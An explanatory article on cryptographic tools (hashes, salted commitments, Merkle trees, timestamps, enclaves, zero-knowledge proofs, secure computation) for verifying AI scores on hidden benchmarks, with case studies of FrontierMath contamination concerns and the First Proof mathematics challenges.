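# Cryptographic commitments and secure computation for checking AI scores on hidden tests

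## What outsiders cannot check about a hidden test, and the tools that can help

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks that people use to measure and compare AI models. Many of the best-known benchmarks are public, so anyone can rerun them and look for mistakes. But developers train language models on huge amounts of web text, including copies of benchmarks, and a model trained on the questions can score well by recalling the answers. Researchers call this contamination. Some organisations respond by keeping their tests hidden. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of relying on such organisations, uses the term "private evaluator" for any organisation that hides some or all of its evaluation process.

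A hidden test is easier to keep out of training data, but outsiders can't check its scores. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have studied how to show that something is true of a secret without revealing the secret. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) applied several of these cryptographic techniques to language-model benchmarks, and other groups have since built their own systems.

### What the reader takes on trust

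Suppose an evaluator, the party that owns the hidden test, writes 500 items, each a question with its reference answer or grading rule. The evaluator runs a closed model on them, one whose developer keeps the weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) private, and announces a score of 71%, or 355 items right. Outsiders have not seen the items, the answer key (the reference answers to all the items) or the model's replies. A reader who accepts the score accepts at least five separate claims: that the evaluator fixed the test beforehand, that the named model took it, that the evaluator graded the answers by the stated rule, that the developer had not seen the items, and that the items are sound.

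Fixing the test beforehand matters because small changes afterwards can raise the score by a few percentage points. Suppose a model gets 355 out of 500 items right, or 71%. If the evaluator drops 20 items that the model got wrong, perhaps honestly believing they were ambiguous, the score becomes 355 out of 480, or 74%. Accepting ten disputed answers instead gives 73%. An outsider who sees only the final percentage cannot tell whether either change was made.

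Model names are looser labels than they look. In late 2024 a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a hidden set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and 88% when it could spend far more computing power on each one. The o3-medium that OpenAI later released to the public scored 53% on the same set, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Someone who remembered only "o3" and "88%" would have expected far too much of the product. (A developer can also test many variants in private and publish the best result, which is a related but separate trouble.)

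Grading can go wrong even when nobody cheats. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in a widely used open-source scoring program. The program stripped a formatting marker from the reference answers before passing them to a checker that needed it, so the checker rejected many correct answers. Even the benchmark's own reference solutions scored only about 70%, so a model's score of 71% could not be taken to mean that it got 71% of the answers right. The researchers could find the bug because the test and the scoring code were public. On a hidden test with a private grading script, only the evaluator could have found it.

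The claim that the developer had not already seen the items has caused the most open controversy. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly private mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems, and has all the statements and solutions except the solutions to a 50-problem holdout set. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems did not know this. An Epoch AI statement in the online discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* mentions a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not use the material in training. OpenAI may well have kept to it, but outsiders cannot inspect a verbal agreement or check that OpenAI honoured it.

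How much a leak would raise a score depends on how many copies of the test enter the training data. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on web text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which holds 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. With up to about ten copies, scores stayed near those of clean models. At around 100 copies, they jumped to the ceiling. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, the whole gain disappeared, so the models had memorised solutions rather than become better at mathematics. Even a single copy was enough for almost all the models to predict the text of the test better than any amount of clean training would allow, according to the team's fitted curves.

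These models were tiny, with at most 344 million parameters, and 100 copies of the test made up roughly 2% of the largest one's training data. A developer who logs 500 prompts once has far less test material to train on, and the logs would hold the questions without the answer key. However, larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies, and a developer who deliberately trained on leaked items could repeat them as often as it liked. The threshold of 100 copies therefore probably does not carry over to the most capable models, for which it could be higher or lower. It is much clearer that contamination reaches such models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* describes a public coding test that the company had helped to create as "increasingly contaminated" and recommends another.

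The quality of a hidden test's problems is also hard for outsiders to check, as FrontierMath again shows. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page gives the share of problems with errors as 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, but nearly all of the problems were private, so people who relied on the scores had little chance of finding the errors themselves.

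### The dilemma of access

The evaluator in the example has to run a secret model on 500 secret test items, and each obvious place to do this exposes either the model or the items.

The test usually runs on the developer's own servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Evaluators with this access send queries through an interface and see the outputs but not the model's internals, so the developer receives every question in plain text. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey which found that researchers had exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to closed models in this way, under terms of use that allowed the developer to train on them. Outsiders do not know how many of those samples developers went on to use.

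Evaluators try to limit the damage. Scale AI, a data company that runs leaderboards on private tests, by default ranks a model only if no model from the same developer has been prompted with that test before. When it makes an exception, it greys out the entry and notes the risk. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, builds "personal and contractual" relationships with the laboratories. Its technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), acknowledges that its 120 "semi-private" tasks still carry some risk of leakage because they have passed through commercial interfaces. Developers can also promise to keep no logs. They have probably kept such promises in most cases, but *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither contracts nor no-logging systems rule out an accidental leak into a later training run.

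The alternative is to move the model to the evaluator. This works well for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the reader then has to trust only the evaluator. The developer of a closed model would have to hand over its most valuable asset. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists theft of weights and leaks of trade secrets among the risks of deeper access. An outsider can work out parts of a model's architecture even from the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received the weights of a leading model just to keep a benchmark secret.

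The best-protected test set in ARC Prize's competition is the fully private one, which has never passed through a commercial interface. It allows no internet access, so it cannot test models that run only on their developers' servers, including the ones most readers want to know about.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe the same choice from the developer's side: either the evaluator hands over the prompts or the developer hands over the weights. Rajore and colleagues include a third option, in which an organisation that both sides trust hosts the prompts and weights together. That organisation then holds both secrets, and the reader has to trust it as well.

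### The tools

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. The standard function SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing one comma in the file produces an unrelated string. Publishing the hash doesn't prevent anyone from altering the file, but it makes changes hard to hide. *Mizan* (2026), a benchmark for Iraqi Arabic, attaches a SHA-256 fingerprint to every published run, so anyone can confirm that the score has not changed since, though not that it was correct originally.

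A commitment fixes a secret without revealing it. Someone who wants to prove next month that they predicted an election today can seal the prediction in an envelope and leave it with a friend. Rajore and colleagues use the similar picture of a locked box. A common digital recipe, which *IMMACULATE* (2026) gives in a paper on auditing language-model services, is

c = Hash(m‖r)

where m is the secret, r is a long random string called the salt, and ‖ means that the two stand end to end. The evaluator publishes c now and can publish m and r, together called the opening, later. Anyone can then recompute the hash and compare. A good commitment is hiding, in that c does not reveal m, and binding, in that the evaluator cannot later produce a different m that fits the same c. The salt is there to prevent guessing. If the secret were the answer to one multiple-choice question, a curious reader could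 hash the letters A to D and see which one matched.

Encryption scrambles a file so that only the holder of a key can read it. It protects test items in storage and on the way to the machine. Ordinary encryption does not protect them during the test, because the model needs the question in readable form to answer it, and whoever runs the model can usually read it too. Special schemes can compute on data while it stays encrypted, but they are considerably slower.

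An enclave, short for trusted execution environment, is a hardware-isolated part of a machine whose memory should be unreadable even to the machine's operator. As Trask and colleagues explain, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a signing key from them, and the manufacturer issues a certificate for that key. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a new temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. It also produces an attestation, a signed report containing hashes of the software the enclave has loaded. The evaluator and the developer each compare those hashes with the software they agreed on. Only then does the evaluator send in the test items and the developer send in the model weights. The enclave runs the test and releases the score. Google DeepMind and several partners tried this on a proprietary model in 2026.

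The arrangement still requires trust. The chip manufacturer and the cloud operator could break it if they colluded, and a flaw in the software inside could also break it. The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the secrets behind it. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, and her colour-blind friend Ben doubts that they differ. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Anna then says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and her chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers, Ben is convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which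 ball is red.

A developer could similarly commit to its weights and prove that a model with those weights produced certain answers. But whoever builds the proof normally needs to hold the secrets, so a developer that proves its own score on a hidden test has to see the items, and the proof hides them only from the public. *IMMACULATE* contrasts enclaves, which run at close to normal speed but depend on trust in hardware, with zero-knowledge proofs, which give stronger guarantees but require much more computation.

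Secure multi-party computation is a protocol that lets parties compute a joint result from private inputs without showing them to each other. Andrew Yao posed the standard example in 1982, in which two millionaires want to know which of them is richer, but neither will say how much they have. A version with boxes shows that this is possible. Each fortune is a whole number of millions from one to ten. Alice sets out ten locked boxes with slots, numbered 1 to 10, and keeps only the key to the box that matches her own fortune. Bob puts a slip in every box. The slip reads "richer" if the box's number is below his own fortune and "not richer" otherwise. Alice opens her one box in private and tells Bob what the slip says. She learns only whether Bob is richer, and Bob does not know which box she opened.

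Real protocols replace the boxes with exchanges of random-looking messages. For a benchmark, the private inputs are the test items and the model's weights instead of the two fortunes, and the protocol reveals only the score. As with the boxes, either side might cheat. Alice could secretly keep all ten keys, and Bob could post false slips. Rajore and colleagues note that the most efficient systems assume that both sides follow the protocol, though others avoid this assumption. The millionaires could also use an enclave. They would check the attestation, type in their balances and wait for the answer. This is simpler and much faster, but they would have to trust the chip's maker.

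None of these tools supports all five claims. An enclave or a multi-party protocol can keep the items from the developer during one run, but it cannot rule out that a contractor leaked them last year or that they passed through the developer's interface in an earlier test. To check soundness, a competent person has to read the items. Cryptography can help there only by showing that the evaluator used the same items that person read.

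| Tool | Claims it can support | Whom the reader must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the test file | The evaluator fixed the test beforehand (anyone can check once the file is public) | The evaluator, to have used that file, run the named model and graded as stated |
| Salted commitment | The evaluator fixed the test beforehand, with the items still secret; an auditor can judge the soundness of any items that the evaluator opens | The evaluator, on the same points as with a hash |
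| Encryption | The developer did not see the items in storage or in transit | Everyone who holds a key, and whoever runs the model on the decrypted items |
| Enclave with attestation | The developer did not see the items during the run; the grading followed the stated rule; the named model took the pre-fixed test, if the agreed software checks both against published hashes or commitments | The chip manufacturer and the cloud operator, not to collude; the people who wrote and reviewed the software |
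| Zero-knowledge proof | A model with the committed weights took the committed test; the grading followed the stated rule | Nobody for the calculation itself; the party that builds the proof, to protect the secrets it holds; the developer, to have committed to the weights of the named model |
| Secure multi-party computation | The developer did not see the items during the run; the score came from the agreed calculation | In the most efficient systems, both parties, to follow the protocol; in all of them, both parties, to enter the real test and the real model |

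## Publishing a hash of the test set and answer key

Publishing a hash is the easiest way for an evaluator to support the claim that it fixed its test beforehand. The evaluator needs no special hardware and no help from the developer, and for most benchmarks the computation takes less than a second. However, the evaluator needs to get the details right, because it usually can't repair a badly made commitment once the scores are out.

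### The procedure

The evaluator with 500 items first puts everything that determines the score into one file: the items, the answer key, the grading code and the scoring rule. The scoring rule states, for example, how many attempts a model gets and what happens to an answer that the grader cannot read. If the file left out the grading code, the evaluator could still change the score without changing the test. If a language model does the grading, the file should also include its exact version and instructions.

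The evaluator needs to write down exact rules for turning the test into bytes, because hash functions work on bytes and two files that look identical on a screen can differ in their line endings or in how they encode an accented letter. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes NoCherry, a system that lets outsiders check that the owner of a private dataset did not hand-pick the sample shown to auditors. NoCherry's specification fixes the encoding down to the width of each integer and includes worked examples so that independently written programs can agree on every byte.

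The evaluator then draws a random salt r and computes

c = H(r ‖ data)

where H is the hash function and data is the file. The recipe given earlier has the salt at the end, which works equally well, but the salt must have a fixed length. Otherwise the evaluator could later declare that the salt was r plus the whole of item 1, and that the test began at item 2. The bytes would be the same, so the hash would match, and a test of 500 items would have become a test of 499.

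The evaluator publishes c, gets an independent timestamp for it, and only then runs the models. It later opens the commitment by releasing r and the file on whatever schedule it has promised.

### What hiding and binding require

Hiding and binding depend on different properties of the hash. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of binding, which requires only that nobody can feasibly open the same c to two different secrets. Some files must share a hash, because there are far more possible files than possible hashes, so the protection comes from the difficulty of finding two that do.

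Binding needs collision resistance, which means that nobody can find any two inputs with the same hash. This is necessary because the evaluator might cheat, and it can prepare both files before it publishes anything. A weaker property, second-preimage resistance, means that nobody can find another file that matches a given one. That would be enough if an honest evaluator made the file and a stranger tampered with it afterwards. For a hash of n bits, a blind search for a collision takes about 2^(n/2) tries, against about 2^n for a second preimage. Finding a collision in SHA-256 this way would take about 2^128 tries, which is far out of reach.

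Shortening the hash quickly removes this margin. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) seals its predictions about which research topics will grow. It prints only 16 characters (64 bits) of one hash and keeps the full value in a timestamped list available under agreement. To fool a reader who sees only the 16 characters, someone would need about 2^32 (four billion) tries to find a colliding pair, which one graphics card can do in minutes. Evaluators should publish all 64 characters.

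Collision resistance alone does not ensure that a hash hides the file's contents. A function that outputs a file's SHA-256 hash followed by the file's first letter is as collision-resistant as SHA-256, but it reveals that letter. To argue that a hash is hiding, cryptographers therefore treat it as a random oracle, an idealised function that returns a fresh random value for every new input, and require a salt that nobody can guess. Karamuk and colleagues assume collision resistance for binding and a random oracle for hiding, as does *VeriRouter* (2026), a design for checking how a service routes requests among language models. Karamuk and colleagues use salts with 256 bits of randomness, and *VeriRouter* uses salts with at least 252.

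### Guessing the answers

Without a salt, anyone can recover a single four-option answer from its hash in at most 4 guesses. A ten-answer key is not much safer, because it has only 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible values and a laptop can hash them all in about a second.

A single hash over 100 answers looks much safer, since 4^100 is about 1.6 × 10^60. No computer can search that blindly. However, anyone with a complete guess can still confirm it, and a strong model supplies a nearly complete guess. Suppose the developer has the questions in its logs and its model gets 95 of the 100 right. The number of keys that differ from the model's answers in exactly five places is

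C(100, 5) × 3^5 ≈ 18 billion

A graphics card computes billions of SHA-256 hashes per second, so the developer would probably have the exact key within a minute. If the model gets 98 right, only 44,550 candidates remain. If it gets 80 right, about 2 × 10^30 remain, which is too many for the attack to work. An unsalted hash of an answer key therefore becomes less safe as models improve, which is a problem for a benchmark meant to be used for years.

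A 128-bit salt fixes both problems. For every candidate key, the guesser would also have to try up to 2^128 salts, about 3.4 × 10^38, so even someone who holds the correct key can't confirm it. The evaluator has to choose the salt at random and keep it secret until the commitment is opened. The word "salt" has a looser meaning in password systems, which store the salt openly beside the hash. There it stops attackers from reusing tables of precomputed hashes, but it doesn't make any one password harder to guess.

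### Opening one item at a time

If the evaluator publishes one hash of the whole file, it has to open the whole file for anyone to check any part of it. A Merkle tree lets the evaluator open individual items instead, for example to settle a dispute about one item or to let an auditor inspect a random sample.

Take eight items, each with its own salt. The evaluator hashes each item with its salt to get eight leaves, L1 to L8. It hashes the leaves in pairs to get N12, N34, N56 and N78, then hashes those in pairs to get N1234 and N5678, and finally hashes these two to get the root. It publishes only the root. To open item 3, it releases the item, the salt s3 and three hashes: L4, N12 and N5678. The reader then computes four values:

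- L3 = H(0 ‖ s3 ‖ item 3)
- N34 = H(1 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)
- N1234 = H(1 ‖ N12 ‖ N34)
- root = H(1 ‖ N1234 ‖ N5678)

If the last value equals the published root, item 3 was in the committed test at that position. Each doubling of the test adds only one hash to the opening, so a test of 500 items needs nine hashes.

The 0 and 1 at the front distinguish leaves from inner nodes. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026) explains that without them, a cheat might pass off an inner node as an item that never existed. That paper also fills up an incomplete tree by repeating the last leaf. This is common, but it means that a seven-item test can have the same root as an eight-item test whose last two items are identical. *PrivaDE* (2025), a design for data marketplaces, writes each item's position into its leaf, which removes the ambiguity. Committing to the number of items also works.

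Each leaf needs its own salt because opening item 3 reveals L4. If the leaves had no salts, readers could test guesses at item 4 against L4. If all the leaves shared one salt, opening item 3 would reveal that salt and expose item 4 in the same way. The evaluator can avoid storing hundreds of salts by deriving them all from one master secret, as the reference program of Karamuk and colleagues does.

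Small benchmarks may not need a tree. Karamuk and colleagues publish the full list of salted hashes, which takes up about 67 bytes per item, or about 34 kilobytes for 500 items. Committing to 100,000 items took their program 200 milliseconds on a laptop.

### Who vouches for the date

A hash on the evaluator's own website is weak evidence of when the evaluator made it, and an author can set the dates in a code repository. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a paper on a model that translates questions into database queries, acknowledges this weakness. Its team hashed its experimental plans in a private repository, and the paper describes the commit times as the team's own records. The team first added one plan and one set of predictions to the repository together with their results. It intends to use an external registry in future.

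A timestamp authority that follows the internet standard RFC 3161 can serve as an external witness. The evaluator sends it the hash, and the authority signs the hash together with the current time. As *FLSSM* (2025) describes, anyone can then check the signature with the authority's public key. The authority never sees the test, but the reader has to trust it to keep its clock accurate and its signing key secure.

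OpenTimestamps instead ties the hash to a block of the Bitcoin ledger, which shows that the file existed by the time of that block. No single organisation vouches for the time, but the block arrives with a delay. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) used the service for seven steps of a study. The block came before the first results for four steps, and 5 to 22 minutes after them for the other three. For those three, only the study's own logs show that the plan came first. An evaluator can avoid this problem by waiting for the block before starting the run.

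Karamuk and colleagues use several independent servers, each of which signs a receipt recording when the commitment arrived. The reader decides beforehand which servers' receipts to require, and will accept a false date only if every one of those servers colludes or has a wrong clock.

In a commitment that has to last for years, signatures may prove weaker than hashes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported AI-found attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. Aumasson (2026) responded in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, arguing that language models will not break symmetric cryptography, the family that includes hash functions. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where*, reports that OpenAI and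 Anthropic confirmed in December that unreleased models had found weaknesses in algorithms the companies did not name, and that Chrome will stop trusting one common type of signing key for certificate authorities in March 2027. It is unclear whether any of this affects timestamp authorities. Still, an OpenTimestamps proof links the file to the block through hashes, so an evaluator that collects one alongside an authority's timestamp doesn't depend on a single signature scheme. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of how language models turn written theories into code, collected both.

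### Hashmarks: answers that anyone can test

The schemes described so far hide the answers from everyone until the commitments are opened. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed a benchmark with readable questions and hashed answers, called a hashmark, so that people could check answers immediately without the evaluator. Bricman was concerned with tests of dangerous knowledge, such as knowledge about biological weapons, where an ordinary public answer key would amount to a manual.

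Several experts write questions and answers. Each expert hashes the answers, with the question as salt, and sends the questions and hashes to an auditor. The auditor passes each expert's questions to the other experts, who answer those they feel sure about and hash their answers in the same way. The auditor discards every question that has too few answers or whose hashes don't match, and publishes the rest. This lets the auditor check that the experts agree without receiving the answers in readable form. Anyone can test a model by hashing its answers and looking for matches.

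Each question serves as the salt for its own answer, so an attacker has to start afresh for each question. But the questions are public, so guessing remains possible. Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash function. With the paper's settings, one core of an ordinary 2023 processor computes about one hash a minute. An attacker could still try every answer to a four-option question in four minutes. Trying a list of 10,000 chemical names would take one core about a week, though a machine with 100 such cores could finish in under two hours. Honest users would also need more than eight hours on one core to check 500 answers.

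An attacker can search faster by asking a language model for its most probable answers and trying those first, which Bricman calls likelihood prioritization. If the right answer is among the model's hundred most probable, one core finds it within 100 minutes. Bricman concedes that slow hashing and salting are the only protections, and aims to make the search take a lot of computation rather than make it impossible. That seems reasonable for obscure facts, but the attack takes less computation as models get better at predicting answers.

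The format also limits which questions a test can include. Only identical text matches, so "NaCl" would not match "sodium chloride". Questions need short, exact answers that are hard to guess, such as a chemical's standard name or its formula in a fixed notation. This excludes yes-or-no questions, essays and most programming tasks. A hashmark also does not stop a developer from lying about its score in either direction, though Bricman suggested that zero-knowledge proofs might one day help.

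*P4Bench*, a later paper by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, publishes problems but keeps the answers private, and a developer submits a zero-knowledge proof that its answers are correct. The problems are puzzles whose solutions a program can check directly, such as finding values that make a logical formula true, so the developer can't pass off a wrong answer as correct. However, a proof of correctness alone would not show that a language model, rather than a conventional solver, had found the answer.

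*CapBencher* makes the published answers less informative instead of hashing them. The benchmark's creator prepares several logically correct answers to each question and publishes one at random. With two equally good answers per question, even a perfect model should match only about half the key. A model that scores far above that has probably seen the key, so the benchmark also helps detect contamination.

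### Benchmarks that have published hashes

Few hidden tests come with a public commitment. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) provides one for a test of medical-physics calculations. Public programs generate the test's 1,200 hidden items from seeds derived from a secret 32-byte key. Nusrat publishes a SHA-256 hash of the list of item identifiers and parameters, along with hashes of the software packages, which fix the wording of the questions and the grader. The secret key largely serves as a salt, since nobody can predict the parameters without it. Publishing the key would reveal the whole test, because anyone could then regenerate the items.

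Nusrat has not opened the commitment and does not publish the test items. The hash fixes the test for models scored from now on, but for the paper's 12 models, this holds only if readers can verify that the hash existed before the runs.

For *Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark of whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge, the team hashed the test files, the grader and the model settings before scoring, accepted only results whose dataset hash matched, and then released everything. Outsiders can therefore inspect the test, but the team used the hashes mainly to check its own runs. *BulkPR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents handle queues of proposed code changes, promises to release its hidden material under a published fingerprint.

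So one benchmark has been released in full, one has a promised release and one is still sealed. It seems that no evaluator has yet published a hash of a hidden test, reported closed models' scores on it and later released the test so that anyone can check it against the hash. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Cheng, Wohnig and colleagues, 2025) proposes that test authors routinely commit to hashes of their tests and answers, then later reveal a random part. Karamuk and colleagues built NoCherry for that purpose, but nobody has yet used its current version in production.

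### What a hash leaves open

Committing to a test does not show that the test is good. After the runs, Nusrat read a report on radiation shielding that some of the items relied on, and found two points on which the items misstated it or left something open. Of the nine answers from the four best models that the grader marked wrong, four followed the report on these points. Nusrat kept the frozen grading and separately reported how much the two points changed the scores. This is a good way to handle faults found after the runs, because readers see both the original score and the effect of the fault. Catching faults beforehand requires a competent reviewer. Rajore and colleagues warn that a dishonest owner may try to fool the auditor, for example by showing a better test than the one it will use, so the reviewer should recompute the hash from the files under review.

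The evaluator can also commit to several tests. If ten items each have two defensible answers, there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible answer keys, and the evaluator can privately hash and timestamp all of them. After seeing the results, it can open the commitment to the key that gives the most convenient score and never mention the others. The hash matches and the timestamp is genuine. Binding doesn't prevent this, because the evaluator reveals the same key it hashed.

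The remedy is to make the commitment public before the run, in a place where readers would notice a second one, under a name that includes the benchmark and its version. Karamuk and colleagues' servers enforce this by accepting only one commitment for each combination of signing key, series title and sequence number. If the reader fixes that combination in advance and demands a receipt from every server on a list, one honest server is enough to prevent a second valid version. The evaluator could still start again under another name or key, so someone has to tie each key to an accountable institution. An evaluator with good reasons for several versions can list them all. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* does this with four sealed lists from successive versions of its method, so the team cannot hide the three that do worst.

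Score reports should also include the hash c. If two reports include the same hash, their scores refer to the same test. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) suggests that developers could use this to show progress between models on a private benchmark.

Formatting causes the most trivial failures. If an editor changes the test file's line endings, the hash no longer matches, and outsiders can't tell this accident from fraud. In *LuthorSQL*, one plan contained a placeholder for details of the run. The team later filled it in, and the stored hash now matches only the first version in the repository. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) writes the hash of each evaluation plan into that plan's header. Adding the hash changes the file, so anyone recomputing it needs an explicit rule for how to treat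 that line.

Before publishing c, the evaluator should archive the exact bytes it hashed, together with the salt, and have a second person recompute c from the archive. Corrections belong in a separate file. If the test itself has to change, the evaluator can follow *BulkPR-Bench*, which creates a new version for any change to the frozen bytes and repeats the affected checks for leaks and errors.

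## Commit-and-reveal schedules

A hash with a reliable date proves that a test existed by that date. Its value as evidence about a score depends on what else had happened by then. A commit-and-reveal schedule orders the evaluator's and developer's steps so that each side must choose before it learns what would help it cheat.

### The order of events

A full schedule has six steps:

1. The evaluator publishes a commitment to the items, the answer key and the grading code.
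2. The developer freezes the model, for instance by publishing a hash of its weights.
3. The evaluator releases the items but keeps the answer key secret.
4. The developer locks the model's answers by publishing them, or a salted hash of them.
5. The evaluator opens its commitment, and the developer opens its own if it has published only a hash.
6. Anyone who wants to can recompute the hashes and the score.

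If the evaluator commits to the items and the answer key separately, readers can already check the items at step 3.

Swapping steps 1 and 2 lets a dishonest evaluator choose items by their results if it can query the frozen model before committing. Suppose it writes 600 candidate items and the model gets 426 of them right, or 71%. Leaving out 100 of the failures raises the score to 426 out of 500, or 85%, while leaving out 100 of the successes lowers it to 65%. An advantage of the swapped order is that nobody can have trained the frozen model on items written after it was frozen. This order is safe as long as the evaluator can't query the model before committing.

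If steps 2 and 3 are swapped, a dishonest developer can pay experts to solve the released items, train the model on their solutions and only then freeze it. If the evaluator opens the key before the developer has locked the answers, the developer can copy it. Steps 3 and 4 can't be swapped unless the items have leaked, because a model can't answer questions it hasn't received. If scoring comes before the reveal, only the evaluator can score the answers, and nobody can detect a false score until the key is revealed. If the evaluator commits to the key only after the answers are in, it can pick whichever defensible reference answers produce the score it wants.

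Even the correct order leaves a gap between steps 3 and 4, when the developer has the items but has not yet locked any answers. A hash of the answers proves that they existed by a certain time, but not who wrote them. A longer gap gives people more time to help with the answers. In a February 2026 test of research mathematics, the gap lasted about a week.

### First Proof: the first batch

On 5 February 2026, eleven mathematicians posted ten research questions with encrypted solutions (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof*). Each question had come up in one author's research, and that author had proved the answer in roughly five pages or less but had not put the proof online. The team released the solutions on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try the questions with any AI system and full internet access. The team asked for complete transcripts but set no formal grading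 scheme, and it considered ten questions too few for a benchmark.

Of the six steps, the organisers followed those for sealing the solutions and opening them on time, but they did not require anyone to freeze a model or commit to an answer.

OpenAI used that freedom. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), one of its researchers describes trying the questions on a model that was still in training. The model solved problems 9 and 10 at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training went on. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry promising strategies, asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented, and chose the best of several attempts for some problems. OpenAI does not describe training the model on the questions, but outsiders could have ruled this out more easily if the company had frozen the model first.

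OpenAI posted its ten attempts at midnight Pacific time at the end of 13 February, around the time the organisers' solutions came out. Its chief scientist thought that six were probably correct, according to Howlett (2026), in *First Proof is AI's toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. The company then withdrew its proof of problem 2, partly because of the organisers' published commentary, leaving problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 from the six. The withdrawal makes it implausible that OpenAI copied the solutions, but in general anyone who posts answers after a reveal needs an earlier hash or timestamp to show they wrote them first.

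Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini 3 Deep Think model. Feng, Jung and colleagues report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (2026) that a majority of expert assessments accepted its solutions to problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, with some disagreement about problem 8. They published the raw prompts and outputs. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* gives the same totals for problems solved, five for OpenAI and six for Google DeepMind. Together, the two systems probably solved every problem except 1 and 3.

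Amateurs also took part. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) describes how one person directed two instances of Anthropic's Claude for about 48 hours, with OpenAI's Codex as verifier. Howlett reports that when the organisers tested publicly available models with one attempt per prompt, the models produced correct proofs only for problems 9 and 10.

Both of those problems had close precedents in print. Problem 9 extends a theorem that its author had published with two colleagues in 2024. The model's solution to problem 10 was better than the author's, but a later search found its main idea in an older paper. For problem 1, the leak was a very short proof sketch that its author, Martin Hairer, had once posted on his homepage. One model cited the sketch as if it were a detailed proof, and none of the models in the organisers' trials filled in the gaps. So even if the encryption worked perfectly, parts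 of the answers had already been public for years. A commitment can't reveal earlier publication, because it covers only the evaluator's copy.

The questions had also reached two developers before the official release. Over several weeks, the team had tried about 20 candidate questions on Google's and OpenAI's models, with the option to share data for training switched off. Abouzaid and colleagues note that Google still kept such queries for 3 days and OpenAI for 30, and they read the terms as allowing some to be kept for longer. The team ran the last trials on 4 and 5 February, so OpenAI's 30-day retention period ended after the challenge did. The team tried to keep the solutions private, and a developer that looked at the queries would have gained at most a head start on the questions.

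### Why the organisers ran the second batch themselves

The larger problem with the first batch was that nobody could tell how much of each proof came from a machine. The rules barred mathematical help from humans, but Howlett reports that several entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues between people and models. A transcript isn't enough to verify this, because a participant can leave things out of it.

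For the second batch, the organisers therefore closed the gap between releasing the questions and collecting the answers by running the systems themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first batch and "near-guaranteed" in the second. Each entrant submitted a program that called publicly available models. Between 28 May and 1 June, the organisers ran each program on a fresh cloud machine, giving it all ten problems and up to 24 hours to work without further human input. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the people who ran the tests knew the systems only as A, B, C and D.

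They also tightened the preliminary trials by letting problem authors query models only under terms that barred the provider from retaining any data. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was not available on those terms, so nobody tried it before the real run. The models that the problem authors did try solved none of the ten problems in the final set.

About 30 specialists then refereed the solutions without knowing which system had produced them. For seven of the ten problems, they rated at least one solution as essentially flawless or needing only minor revisions. The best system, from a team led from ETH Zurich, solved six, according to Nature. Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt per problem cost $117 in total, while the most expensive entry, from the University of California, Los Angeles, cost $4,799.

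Three of the systems solved problem 2 by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a related question, so existing literature still mattered. In a statement written before the tests, the author had predicted that a solver would have to either find a new proof or recognise the earlier paper and adapt its proof.

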